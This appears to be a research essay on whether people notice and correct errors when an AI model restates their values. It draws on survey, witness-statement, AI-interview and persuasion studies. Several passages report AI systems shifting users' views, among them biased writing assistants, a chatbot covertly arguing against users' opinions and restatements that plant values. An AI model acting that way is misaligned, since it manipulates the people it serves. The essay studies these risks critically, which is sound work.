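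### What Maria would probably catch

No published experiment has shown people these particular errors, so the following estimates are partly guesswork.

Maria would almost certainly catch a wrong fact, such as a restatement about her mother instead of her father. She would probably also reject "You're comfortable with putting your father in a home", because it contradicts a strong opinion she expressed a few minutes before. People in the moral survey missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers, but the reversed answers looked like their own. When people can easily blame a model for the error, perhaps one in ten to one in five would miss such a direct contradiction. Maria would also have a good chance of catching "Money isn't a major concern for you" if she has a mortgage.

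Whether Maria would notice the error in restatement C is harder to predict. She may never have ranked her father against her independence, and people are more likely to accept false answers to questions they feel unsure about. But the ranking makes her sound selfish, which should make her read it again. Her chances of noticing the error are perhaps about even. They would be worse if the model wrote "You've learned to protect your independence while caring for your father", which implies much the same priority but sounds like praise.

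She would probably miss most of the subtler changes. "You'd prefer not to put your father in a home" is broadly consistent with what she said, so it wouldn't seem wrong to her. A sympathetic guess that she would feel guilty, or a sentence about finding care that fits around her job, could easily pass for understanding. She might also accept "You're opposed to care homes" unless she happened to think of someone else's father.

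If the restatement left out her job, she would have a fair chance of noticing, because she had mentioned only a few things and the job is what makes the decision difficult. An omission would be much easier to miss after an hour-long interview, just as doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most omissions.

Restatement B gives her almost nothing to catch. She could read it carefully, know herself well and honestly say yes.

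## Whether people say so when a restatement is wrong

Maria may notice an error and still not mention it. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), older adults and relatives who lived elsewhere read summaries that a language model had written from sensor data about the older person. One woman saw that hers were partly wrong, but by the fourth check-in she had resigned herself to it. "I guess I just need to accept the inaccuracies," she told the researchers. The mistakes annoyed her, but she didn't think they affected her, and she asked for no changes. She had left a comment, apparently to explain that she had been at the doctor's and hadn't taken a nap, but her relative took the last line of it for a joke.

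This is one way the fourth premise can fail. The woman spoke up once, to little effect, and then more or less gave up.

### Why someone might let an error pass

Suppose Maria reads restatement C ("You care about your father, but your independence comes first"), thinks it isn't quite right, and confirms it anyway. She may just be in a hurry to get to the advice, or she may defer to the model because she thinks it noticed something in her words that she missed. Either could produce acquiescence, meaning agreement regardless of a statement's content.

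The effect of social desirability, the wish to look good, depends on what the statement says. Maria would happily confirm "You're loyal and responsible". She would be more likely to reject C, because it makes her sound selfish, and she might reject it even if it were true. So the wish to look good can make both a "yes" and a "no" unreliable.

The remedy depends on why someone doesn't correct a wrong restatement. A shorter restatement would help if Maria is in a hurry, but not if she thinks the model knows best.

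### How survey researchers measure acquiescence

A single "yes" doesn't show whether someone agrees with this statement in particular or would agree with anything, a tendency called acquiescence. To measure it, researchers show a statement to a random half of their respondents and its opposite to the other half. Suppose 40% of people believe the statement, and acquiescence adds 7 percentage points to agreement with either version. In the first group, 47% will agree with the statement. In the second, 67% will agree with the opposite instead of 60%, and 33% will reject it. The two estimates of belief in the statement, 47% and 33%, differ by 14 points, twice the bias in each. The true figure is halfway between them if the bias is equally strong for both wordings.

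Hill and Roberts (2023) compared opposite wordings of 53 questions about political facts, rumours and norms in the United States and China. In one of their American samples, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result of an election they narrowly lose. When the statement was that candidates need not accept it, only 52% disagreed, so the change of wording moved the answer by 28 points. This question is about as close to values as surveys of this kind get.

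Most of the gaps were smaller. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed Hill and Roberts's questions about the 2016 election and found an average gap of 14.7 points. When they repeated the experiment in August 2025, the gap was 11.7 points on the original survey platform and 4.9 on a panel with more careful respondents. Since each gap includes the bias twice, acquiescence added roughly 2.5 to 7 points to agreement with a typical statement.

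Cruz and colleagues also tried to separate low effort from deference. Hill and Roberts had reported more acquiescence among less educated people, but that result came from 14 respondents whose education the platform had recorded as −3105. Without them, people who claimed a postgraduate degree acquiesced most, which contradicted decades of survey research. Educated people might have half remembered these old controversies and deferred to the researchers on the details. If so, they should have acquiesced less when asked about recent, famous rumours, such as the one about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. But on the original platform, the wording still shifted the answers of self-described postgraduates by nearly 25 points. On the better panel, education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues concluded that careless and fraudulent respondents had produced the pattern.

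Carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap, because it was still about 5 points among the 1,985 people on the better panel who passed every attention check. The experiment also doesn't rule out deference to a chatbot, since it tested only whether educated people defer to researchers about political events.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that most resembles a confirmation screen. The study randomly assigned 1,800 people to one of three versions of a web survey. In one version, a chatbot based on GPT-3 sorted people's open answers into categories, such as the political issue they cared about most, and asked them to confirm the category. Some people confirmed wrong categories. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence and describe the effect as slight. However, a category such as "the economy" is easier to check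 than a sentence that is only partly right.

Someone asking about her own father will probably pay more attention than a paid survey respondent. On these figures, a general habit of agreeing might raise the false acceptance rate by only a few points. But people answering Hill and Roberts's questions had no reason to think the statements summarized their own views.

The test is also harder to run on values. "Your father comes before your job" and "Your job comes before your father" look like opposites, but Maria might say yes to both on different days because she hasn't decided which comes first. A developer testing many users could mistake this indecision for acquiescence.

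### Why a summary invites a "yes"

In conversation, people often put what someone has just said into their own words. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, called this a formulation. Like a restatement, a formulation keeps some of what the speaker said, drops some and rewords the rest. It also puts pressure on the speaker, who is expected to say next whether it is right.

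Conversation analysts have found that agreeing is easier than disagreeing. People usually agree at once, in a word or two. When they disagree, they tend to pause, begin with "well", concede part of what the other person said and then give a reason. They have to work out what is wrong and offer something better, and they also imply that the other person wasn't listening properly. If a friend said "So your independence comes first", Maria might answer, "Well, I wouldn't say first. It's more that I can't afford to stop working." To correct her friend, she has to reveal something about her finances that she may have preferred to keep private.

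People who run meetings and interviews use this. Barnes (2007), in *Formulations and the facilitation of common agreement in meetings talk*, looked at how formulations help a meeting reach agreement. According to *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, television interviewers use them to clarify what a guest has said, but also to transform it or to challenge the guest's claims. A politician expects this and will have practised saying "That's not what I said", but Maria has no reason to be on guard because the AI has been helpful so far.

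Disagreeing is somewhat easier on a screen, because Maria can take her time and needn't worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings. But she can still agree with one tap, whereas to disagree she has to find the faulty phrase and type a better one. A friend who heard Maria hesitate, or say "I suppose so", would realise something was wrong and probably try again, but a confirm button records a reluctant "yes" the same way as an enthusiastic one.

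### Signed witness statements

Police have long relied on confirmed restatements. In many countries, an officer interviews a witness, writes up the account in the first person and asks the witness to sign it as accurate. Courts and investigators then use the statement, often without any recording of what the witness said.

*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared signed statements with recordings of the interviews, detail by detail, in 15 British cases. Ten of the cases were thefts, and the statements averaged fewer than three handwritten pages. All 15 statements contained errors. Adding up the counts for each case gives these totals.

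| Error | Details affected, out of 3,572 | What the witness said | What the witness signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 520 | "I didn't actually see any damage." | Nothing |
| Intrusion | 252 | Nothing | "There were no obstructions to my view." |
| Distortion | 209 | "Few of the lads" | "Gang of youths" |
| Contradiction | 10 | "Couldn't hear what was being said" | "I recall the conversation during this" |

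Excluding omissions, about 15% of the details in the signed statements were things the witness hadn't said or had said differently. One statement accounts for 105 of the 252 intrusions, but the share is still about 14% without it. The best statement matched the interview on 87% of details, and the worst on 19%.

Some of these errors probably didn't matter to the witnesses. If nothing had blocked a witness's view, the sentence about obstructions was true even though the officer had supplied it. But the contradiction in the table concerns whether the witness could hear the people involved, and the missing remark about damage could have mattered to a defendant. The sample is small and comes from a 2001 evaluation, although Milne and colleagues say the way officers produce statements has hardly changed since.

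A signature doesn't show why the witness signed. Milne and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach in which witnesses failed to detect changes that researchers had secretly made to their statements, so many of the 15 may not have noticed the errors. Others may have noticed and deferred to the officer, much as Estroff suggested that patients do with clinicians. "Gang of youths" sounds like police language, and a witness who had said "lads" could reasonably assume that the officer knew how to word a statement. Whatever their reasons, they had been formally asked in a criminal case to check a short account of something they had seen, and they approved it with the errors in it.

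Some legal systems add safeguards. According to *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, police in Norway should read the interview report aloud for the suspect to adopt, and the defence should have a chance to examine it. The recording is the actual evidence, but in practice lawyers and courts use the signed report. Milne and colleagues would go further and record all interviews on video, while a chatbot's developer already has a record of the conversation.

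### Whether a machine is easier to contradict

People seem to feel more at ease with an AI interviewer. Of the 66 respondents in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, 47% said they felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher, and 64% felt free to express themselves. French voters interviewed by Geiecke and Jaravel's AI a few days before the 2024 election often praised it for not judging them. Of these voters, 49% would choose an AI again and 15% would prefer a human.

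But these answers are about telling a machine things, not correcting it. Someone who doesn't feel judged might admit that she can't stand living with her father, which would give the model better material for a restatement. She might still not bother to correct the restatement if it was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people object to a machine's wording, at least when they are talking to researchers. Participants in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) read versions of their own thoughts that an AI had reworded to be more positive. One said it was "putting words in my mouth", and another accused it of twisting their words. Another objection was to the use of "I". One participant thought the same text would be easier to take from somebody else, who wouldn't be claiming to know everything. A restatement that addresses Maria as "you" might therefore meet less resistance than one written as "I",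 but it might also make her less likely to object when it is wrong.

Another participant didn't care what the AI thought, because "it doesn't think". Such indifference keeps people from deferring to a chatbot, but it also gives them little reason to correct its mistakes.

Some people change what they tell the AI instead of correcting it. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults used an emotional support agent for two weeks. The agent estimated how they felt about events they described, then talked it through with them. Eight participants said it misjudged how strong their emotions were. One of them softened her wording because the agent took her feelings as "way too extreme", and another learned to state the strength of an emotion outright. A third participant shared less after repetitive advice. If Maria stopped saying "never" because the chatbot overreacted to it, the next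 restatement would match her words but still be wrong about her.

People corrected the agent when it asked directly. If someone rated its understanding at 4 or below on a 7-point scale, it asked them to explain, and their corrections covered background facts, memories and unwanted suggestions as well as emotions. People's mood fell by an average of 0.27 points on a 9-point scale in sessions where they corrected the agent, and rose by 0.56 in the others. Being misunderstood is unpleasant in itself, so this doesn't show that correcting the agent made anyone feel worse. But it does suggest that people weren't enjoying the conversations in which the agent most needed correcting, and some of them might have preferred to leave.

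Disagreeing with a machine, then, is probably less embarrassing than disagreeing with a person, but no less work. No study seems to have counted how many people spot an error in an AI's account of their values and approve the account anyway. The photograph experiments by Grassi and colleagues suggest that silence is common when nothing is at stake. Among people in Maria's position who knew that the chatbot would act on restatement C, perhaps one in ten would notice the error and let it go. For an error of emphasis, such as "You'd prefer not to put your father in a home", the share could easily be half.

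### AI interviews that end with a summary

In one of the interviews they designed, Geiecke and Jaravel had GPT-4o ask 107 Americans why they had chosen their education and occupation. The interview ended almost exactly as a values interview would, with the model writing a detailed summary of the person's answers and asking how well the summary described their reasons, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well).

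The average rating was 3.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. People could answer only in whole numbers, so these figures imply that nobody chose 1 or 2. About 78% must have given the summary a 4 and the rest a 3.

This could mean that all the summaries were good. People had just spent the interview explaining why they chose a degree or a job, and those reasons are easier to state than values. Respondents are also willing to give an AI low ratings. The French voters rated how well the interview captured their views, without a written summary. Their average was 3.31, with a much wider spread, so some must have answered 1 or 2.

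At least one of the summaries probably had a serious fault, though. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same family of model on media interviews, it kept only about half of the key facts. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt asked for more detail, which should have helped, but they don't report comparing the summaries with the transcripts. The model also told people to reply only with a number, so someone who gave a 3 because the summary had left out their mother's influence could not say so.

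Another of their experiments suggests that these ratings measure more than faithfulness. They randomly assigned Americans to describe what gives their life meaning either in an AI interview or in a set of text boxes. Afterwards, the first group rated how well the interview captured their views, and the second rated how well their own writing did. The interviews scored 3.58 and the writing 3.45. A person's own text can't misquote them, so those who marked it down presumably thought they had left something out or put it badly. The interviews may deserve their higher score if they drew more out of people, but a fluent summary could also score higher because it sounds better than anything the person would have written, whether or not it is accurate.

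### Feeling heard and being understood

When asked whether a restatement is accurate, people may also answer based on how the conversation felt. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) defines feeling heard as the perception that someone truly comprehends your thoughts, feelings and preferences, and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. This definition combines comprehension with respect, but a restatement can have either without the other. An attentive, respectful chatbot can still put a person's priorities in the wrong order.

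Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) felt understood when chatbots engaged with their situation in depth, remembered relevant details or recognised unstated feelings. The first two require the model to use what the person said, but the third lets it gain credit by going beyond that. For example, "You'd feel guilty if strangers looked after him" adds a feeling Maria never mentioned, and it could be the sentence that convinces her the chatbot understands.

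Chatbots could make people feel understood before large language models were common. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *If I Hear You Correctly*, built a chatbot interviewer that matched each answer to one of a few likely themes and responded with a suitable paraphrase or summary. One of their examples, "If I hear you right, you care about others and have great leadership potential", is general enough to fit many people. In a study of 206 people, those interviewed by this chatbot gave it an average of 3.3 out of 5 for understanding them, compared with 2.8 for a version without these skills.

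The paraphrasing chatbot's grasp of what participants said was uneven. When it asked about their biggest challenge, its classifiers caught only 36% of the themes they were trained to find, partly because the training answers had come mostly from students and many participants talked about money. Several people complained that its responses were vague and shallow. It still picked up more than the plain chatbot, so its higher rating doesn't prove that the sense of being understood was an illusion. The rating does show that people will give a machine some credit for understanding based on a fairly crude paraphrase.

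Recent AI interviewers do better on such ratings. Two papers share the title *AI Conversational Interviewing*. In the 2024 paper, participants felt that both human and AI interviewers understood their answers. In the 2026 paper, respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and somewhat lower for compassion. Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants people to finish an interview, but a developer could not tell from either rating whether the interviewer would write A or C.

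Quan and colleagues compared how well people felt understood with how accurately an agent estimated their emotions. In each of 1,093 sessions, participants rated their own emotions without seeing the agent's estimates, then rated how well it had understood them. The agent's estimates of how pleasant people felt were fairly good (a correlation of 0.68 with their own ratings), but its estimates of how worked up they were had a correlation of only 0.24. Ratings of understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7 and had little relation to the size of the agent's errors. In interviews afterwards, participants said they felt understood because the agent asked clarifying questions and acknowledged their emotions before giving advice.

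Because the participants never saw the numbers, they were judging the conversation and couldn't object to a particular estimate. Maria would have the restatement in front of her, so her answer should depend more on its accuracy than theirs did. How much more may depend on whether she is asked "Do you feel I've understood you?", which encourages her to rate the conversation, or "Which of these sentences would you change?", which she would answer by going back to the text.

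## How restating can change a person's values

When Maria rereads the text to decide which sentences she would change, she compares it with her values. The fifth premise of the argument for confirmation is that reading the text hasn't changed those values. Sociologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a value is like before anyone puts it into words. It is easier to test whether a few sentences from a model can change someone's mind, and researchers have run several large experiments on this since 2023.

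### Found, made jointly, or formed by being put into words

The sociologists Holstein and Gubrium think the simplest account of interviewing, that it retrieves values people already have, misleads most interviewers. Their book *The Active Interview* calls the person in this account a "vessel of answers". *Animating Interview Narratives* (Holstein and Gubrium, 2011) finds the same assumption even in two schools of interviewing that seem like opposites. Survey interviewers hide their own opinions to avoid disturbing the facts, while "creative" interviewers share their deepest feelings so that the other person will too. A neutral chatbot resembles the survey interviewer and a warm, confiding one resembles the creative interviewer, but both approaches assume that Maria already has values to draw out.

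Holstein and Gubrium themselves think the interviewer and the person interviewed construct the account together (co-construction) in every interview, however neutral the interviewer tries to be. They expect people to repeat an answer on another occasion only to the extent that the occasions are alike. For them, a good answer conveys the person's experience in terms that make sense in that setting, and it doesn't have to match a meaning stored inside the person. By this standard, Maria's "yes" to restatement C ("You care about your father, but your independence comes first") could be a good answer even if it doesn't report a value she already held.

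But they don't claim that people make up their answers from nothing. People draw on their own history and on familiar ways of talking, and Maria didn't invent "Family looks after family" for the chatbot. Some interview researchers are impatient with the whole debate. In *Paradigm Wars Around Interview Methodologies*, a review of two collections edited by Holstein and Gubrium, Wengraf praised the collections' technical advice but complained of "ideological warfare and confusion which helps nobody".

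Charles Taylor, the philosopher whom Klingefjord and colleagues draw on, thinks people have a sense of what matters to them before they can say it, and that putting it into words makes it more definite and partly reshapes it. In one of his examples, a man who is trying to lose weight sees his overeating as degrading. If someone persuades him that he is only choosing between satisfactions, he experiences the struggle differently. But Taylor thinks people can also misdescribe what matters to them, so on his view a restatement can be unfaithful to Maria's values even though they may shift as she reads it.

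### Preferences that people build when asked

Psychologists reached a similar position through experiments. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking about them. Part of the evidence is that people often give different answers to two methods of asking that should produce the same one. In the classic case, researchers offer people two gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. If the researchers were simply reading off a fixed preference, both methods would favor the same gamble.

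Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture instead of the usual archaeology. They propose a "building code" of guidelines for helping people construct a preference without the usual faults. The guidelines depend on what the answer is for, such as designing something or predicting behaviour. If a social worker is planning Maria's father's care with her, a view she forms during the conversation may be just what they need, but if the social worker wants to predict what she will do after his next fall, a view that new could be a poor guide.

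Such views can disappear quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but had returned to baseline a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions.

However, a preference between gambles is very different from a value. Hardly anyone has a view about the price of a gamble before a psychologist asks, but Maria has known her father all her life. Studies of constructed preferences are better evidence about the parts of a restatement that she has never had to think about, which may include the ranking in C.

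### The argument from co-construction

These ideas lead to an argument that confirmation can't show what a person valued beforehand. Applied to C, it goes as follows.

1. Before the conversation, Maria had no settled view about whether her father or her independence comes first.
2. The conversation and the restatement supplied part of the view she ended up with.
3. Different questions or a different wording would have led her to a different view, and she would have confirmed that one too.
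4. A "yes" is evidence for an account only if the person would have been less likely to say it had the account been wrong.
5. Her "yes" is therefore no evidence that she ranked them this way before.

The fourth step is hard to dispute, and the second is harmless by itself, because a good question can help someone say what they already thought. The argument depends on the first and third, which are true of only some values. Maria cared about her father before she opened the chatbot, and she wouldn't have confirmed a statement that she didn't, however it was worded.

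One reply is that many values are stable. Psychologists who repeat Schwartz's questionnaire with the same people years later generally find that those who cared more than others about tradition still do. Even the results from Simon and colleagues partly support this reply, because preferences that return to baseline must have had one. But questionnaires measure broad values. Someone's concern for family and for independence could both stay constant for twenty years without determining which she would put first when her father can no longer manage alone. The reply therefore applies much better to a restatement like "You care about your father" than to one like "Your independence comes first".

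Another reply is that the restatement did change Maria, but that this isn't a problem. Values interviews are designed to lead people away from slogans, and some people who read an AI's account of their values have welcomed a revised view of themselves. If Maria understands herself better afterwards, it seems to matter little that the account doesn't match what she would have said before. But her approval alone can't show that the new view is an improvement, because people also welcome flattery. The students who received Forer's astrological sketch, for example, were pleased with it.

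### Three endings to Maria's conversation

Suppose the model shows Maria restatement C and she thinks about it for a minute. The conversation could end in discovery, clarification or replacement.

In the discovery ending, she remembers that two years ago, when her father was still well, her brother suggested that she move back in with him. She signed a lease across town the same week and told everyone it was for the commute. She had been putting her independence first for years before the model wrote that ranking down, and reading C made her see it.

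In the clarification ending, she says, "It isn't really independence. I want to go on being his daughter, and I couldn't if I were his nurse." She edits the sentence and confirms it. She had never had this thought before, so the new sentence doesn't record an existing one. But it fits what she said earlier, because her father stays out of a care home, his family stays close, and her salary pays for someone to help him wash.

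In the replacement ending, Maria has no view about whether her independence or her father comes first. C sounds sensible and she is tired, so she says yes. By the following week she is telling her brothers that she has to put her independence first. If the model had written "You value your independence, but your father comes first", she would have confirmed that and would be telling them that her father has to come first.

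The fifth premise holds in the discovery ending but fails in the replacement ending. After clarification, it holds for the concern behind the sentence but not for the form she has given that concern, roughly as Taylor would expect. An adviser could safely use the clarified version, but a researcher who wanted to know what carers valued before anyone interviewed them could not.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the values interview that Klingefjord and colleagues ran, says its chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". The institute is right to worry about replacement, but a model would struggle to detect it from the conversation alone, because Maria approves a restatement in all three endings.

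Replacement needn't involve intent to mislead. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. C fits neither description well, because it gives Maria a conclusion about herself without reasons to inspect, yet the model may have written it in good faith.

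### Writing with an opinionated model

In the experiments closest to a confirmation screen, a model suggests text that people can keep, change or ignore. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested text supporting one side.

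People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it was set up to favour in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few of them had just accepted whatever appeared, since on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without help. Most also didn't notice the slant. Even when the suggestions went against their own view, only 30% said the suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

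In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, playing back a recording of each person's writing during the interview. The assistant's suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they thought, so they stopped forming their own thoughts and began judging the suggestion. Many kept anything they didn't disagree with. One participant kept points that they agreed with but "hadn't actually thought of at the time". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong".

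Confirming a restatement requires much the same judgement. Maria can easily judge that C isn't wrong even if she had never thought it. The edit button may even make it easier to accept C. One participant who had drifted from a neutral position was comfortable with the change, explaining, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." But people did reject suggestions about experiences they hadn't had, so Maria would probably reject an invented event more readily than an invented priority.

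In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) report later experiments on weightier subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none, moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the effect.

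Poddar and colleagues (2023) used the same method with 200 people who were introducing themselves to strangers, rather than writing about society as all of these earlier participants were. The assistant favoured one of three topics (interests, work or hospitality), and the results suggest that this affected which topics people talked about. This is a change in what people chose to mention, not in what they valued, but a model that read the introduction afterwards would have only the finished text as evidence.

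### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In everyday use, AI seems to change people's minds much less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI, a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of them then each had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

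Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create openings. When it did bring up UBI, its sentences on the topic totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation. But low exposure only partly explains its weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation (0.36). People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits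 gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The 21 points may also overstate how much people changed, because the researchers asked about UBI immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

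Other work helps explain why open conversations are so effective. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters mainly because it could produce more information, faster. Experts who had practised with a coaching tool could tie with the AI when it was limited to human speed and message length. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people talked with an AI about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

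Familiarity could add to this. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships every day for five days. Some used a model that had a record of earlier sessions, some used one with a profile of them from a survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. In all three groups, people came to see the model as closer to them and more competent, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of this, though after one session, people with a personalised model were less willing to take its advice than the others were.

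The study had no group without a model, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day. It also measured people's attitudes to AI and advice, not their values. Still, it suggests that Maria would be more sceptical of a restatement from a chatbot she had just started using than of one from a chatbot she had used all week.

### What a single restatement might do

Restatements could change people's values more than the 1-point result suggests. The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in passing while people were thinking about something else. A restatement reaches everyone who uses the feature, concerns exactly what they have been talking about, and requires an answer. This makes it more like the writing experiments, where short suggestions moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues found a similar effect of 0.49 points for an open conversation,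 although the issues and questions were different. In both cases, people were concentrating on the topic and producing their own words about it.

On the other hand, much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from information and argument, and a restatement contains almost none of either. This may not protect Maria much, because Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that a back-and-forth with an AI persuaded people little more than a single generic message did. But her father matters more to her than social media does to most people, and she has a lifetime of evidence about him.

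The choice-blindness experiments may be a better guide than any of the persuasion studies, because they changed what people believed about their own answers. In the tablet experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people's attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later, and the shift was larger among those who had also explained the answers. If Maria accepts C and the chatbot then asks her why her independence comes first, she may come to believe that it does as she explains it.

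No published experiment seems to have measured people's values before and after showing them a restatement. A rough guess is that a restatement does almost nothing to values that a person holds firmly and has stated aloud. Among people who have never considered a particular ranking, perhaps 5% to 10% would come away with a view they wouldn't otherwise have had. The upper figure matches the 10-point difference that Jakesch and colleagues found, and the lower one allows for people's views shifting less on a more personal subject. The share could be much higher among people who confirm a sentence like C, which states a ranking that nothing in the conversation supports.

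A restatement can also make someone less certain without giving them a new view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but never increased it. Maria said "never", but she might become less certain after reading "You'd prefer not to put your father in a home".

### Telling the endings apart

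A researcher could try to distinguish discovery, clarification and replacement by asking Maria again after a delay, showing her a rival restatement, or telling her how the model came to write C.

| Test | After discovery | After clarification | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her about her priorities a month later, without showing the restatement | She gives the same ranking | She gives the same reason in new words | She has drifted back, or repeats the model's phrase |
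| Show her "You value your independence, but your father comes first" | She rejects it and mentions the lease | She says that both versions miss the point | She accepts it |
| Explain how the model came to write C | She keeps the ranking because of what she remembers | She keeps her own version because of her reasons for it | She has nothing else to support it and may drop it |

The delay test would detect the kind of shift that Simon and colleagues saw disappear within a week. It would miss shifts that last, as some effects in the social media and tablet experiments did for as long as the researchers followed them. A genuine value can also change in a month, especially if her father has a fall. A view that fades quickly was probably never settled, but one that lasts could have come from any of the three endings.

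The rival restatement tests the third step of the co-construction argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked people into conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. This gives some reason to expect the rival restatement to work. But those corrections could appeal to facts, while nobody can look up whether Maria's father comes first. The rival should be a bare statement as short as C, because an AI that argued for it might talk her out of a ranking she had held for years. If she accepts both versions, she may simply be agreeing with whatever she reads. Asking her to describe her priorities in her own words would help distinguish such agreement from a real change of mind.

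Telling Maria how the restatement came about comes closest to how philosophers assess autonomy. John Christman, for example, holds that a desire is a person's own only if they wouldn't have resisted the way it developed had they been paying attention. The researcher could show Maria that she never mentioned independence, and explain that models bring up autonomy far more often than people do. In the discovery ending, she could dismiss this because she signed the lease before she spoke to a model.

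General warnings don't seem to be enough for this test. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Scientific American that "we told people before, and after, to be careful" and "nothing helped". Showing Maria how a particular sentence differs from her own words might work better, but researchers would have to try it. She could also make up a reason on the spot and sincerely believe that she had always had it, though her brother may remember the lease.

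## Three studies of AI accounts of people's values

Most of the evidence so far comes from related subjects such as survey answers, police statements and summaries of meetings. In three studies closer to the question, a language model described people's values and researchers compared its description with what those people said about themselves. The oldest relies almost entirely on whether people approved of the model's description. The two later studies also asked people to make judgments without knowing what the model had concluded, so their answers could show that the model was wrong.

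### The values interview

Klingefjord and colleagues call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. Each of their 500 participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider when answering, and GPT-4 interviewed them about it. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

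GPT-4's questions were meant to identify "attentional policies", the things a person pays attention to when making a choice. If someone gave a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or what someone they admired would notice. It then had to check that each item mattered to the person in its own right, not just as a means to something else. The person's values card listed these items.

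Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a card, even people who began with a slogan. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and people whose first message sounded ideological felt this as much as anyone else. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same run, also found that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

These figures don't measure the cards' accuracy. The survey asked whether the values people had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, so the answers also cover other people's cards they later voted for. The institute warned that participants were judging only the process, and expected satisfaction to fall once the cards had consequences that some of them disliked.

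Some evidence suggests that people weren't just being polite. Klingefjord and colleagues had two other groups of 300 use Pol.is, a website where people submit comments and vote on each other's. The values interview scored higher on every question they compared. But people have more reason to feel represented after answering attentive questions about their own lives than after voting on strangers' comments, whether or not the card is right.

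### One interview from start to finish

The paper includes a complete interview, so readers can compare a card with what the person said. The participant's opening message called abortion murder, and an automatic rating had scored it as the most ideological. GPT-4 asked for a personal experience. She said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Looking back, she noticed how scared she had been and how her faith had matured, and said she now thinks about how others would feel.

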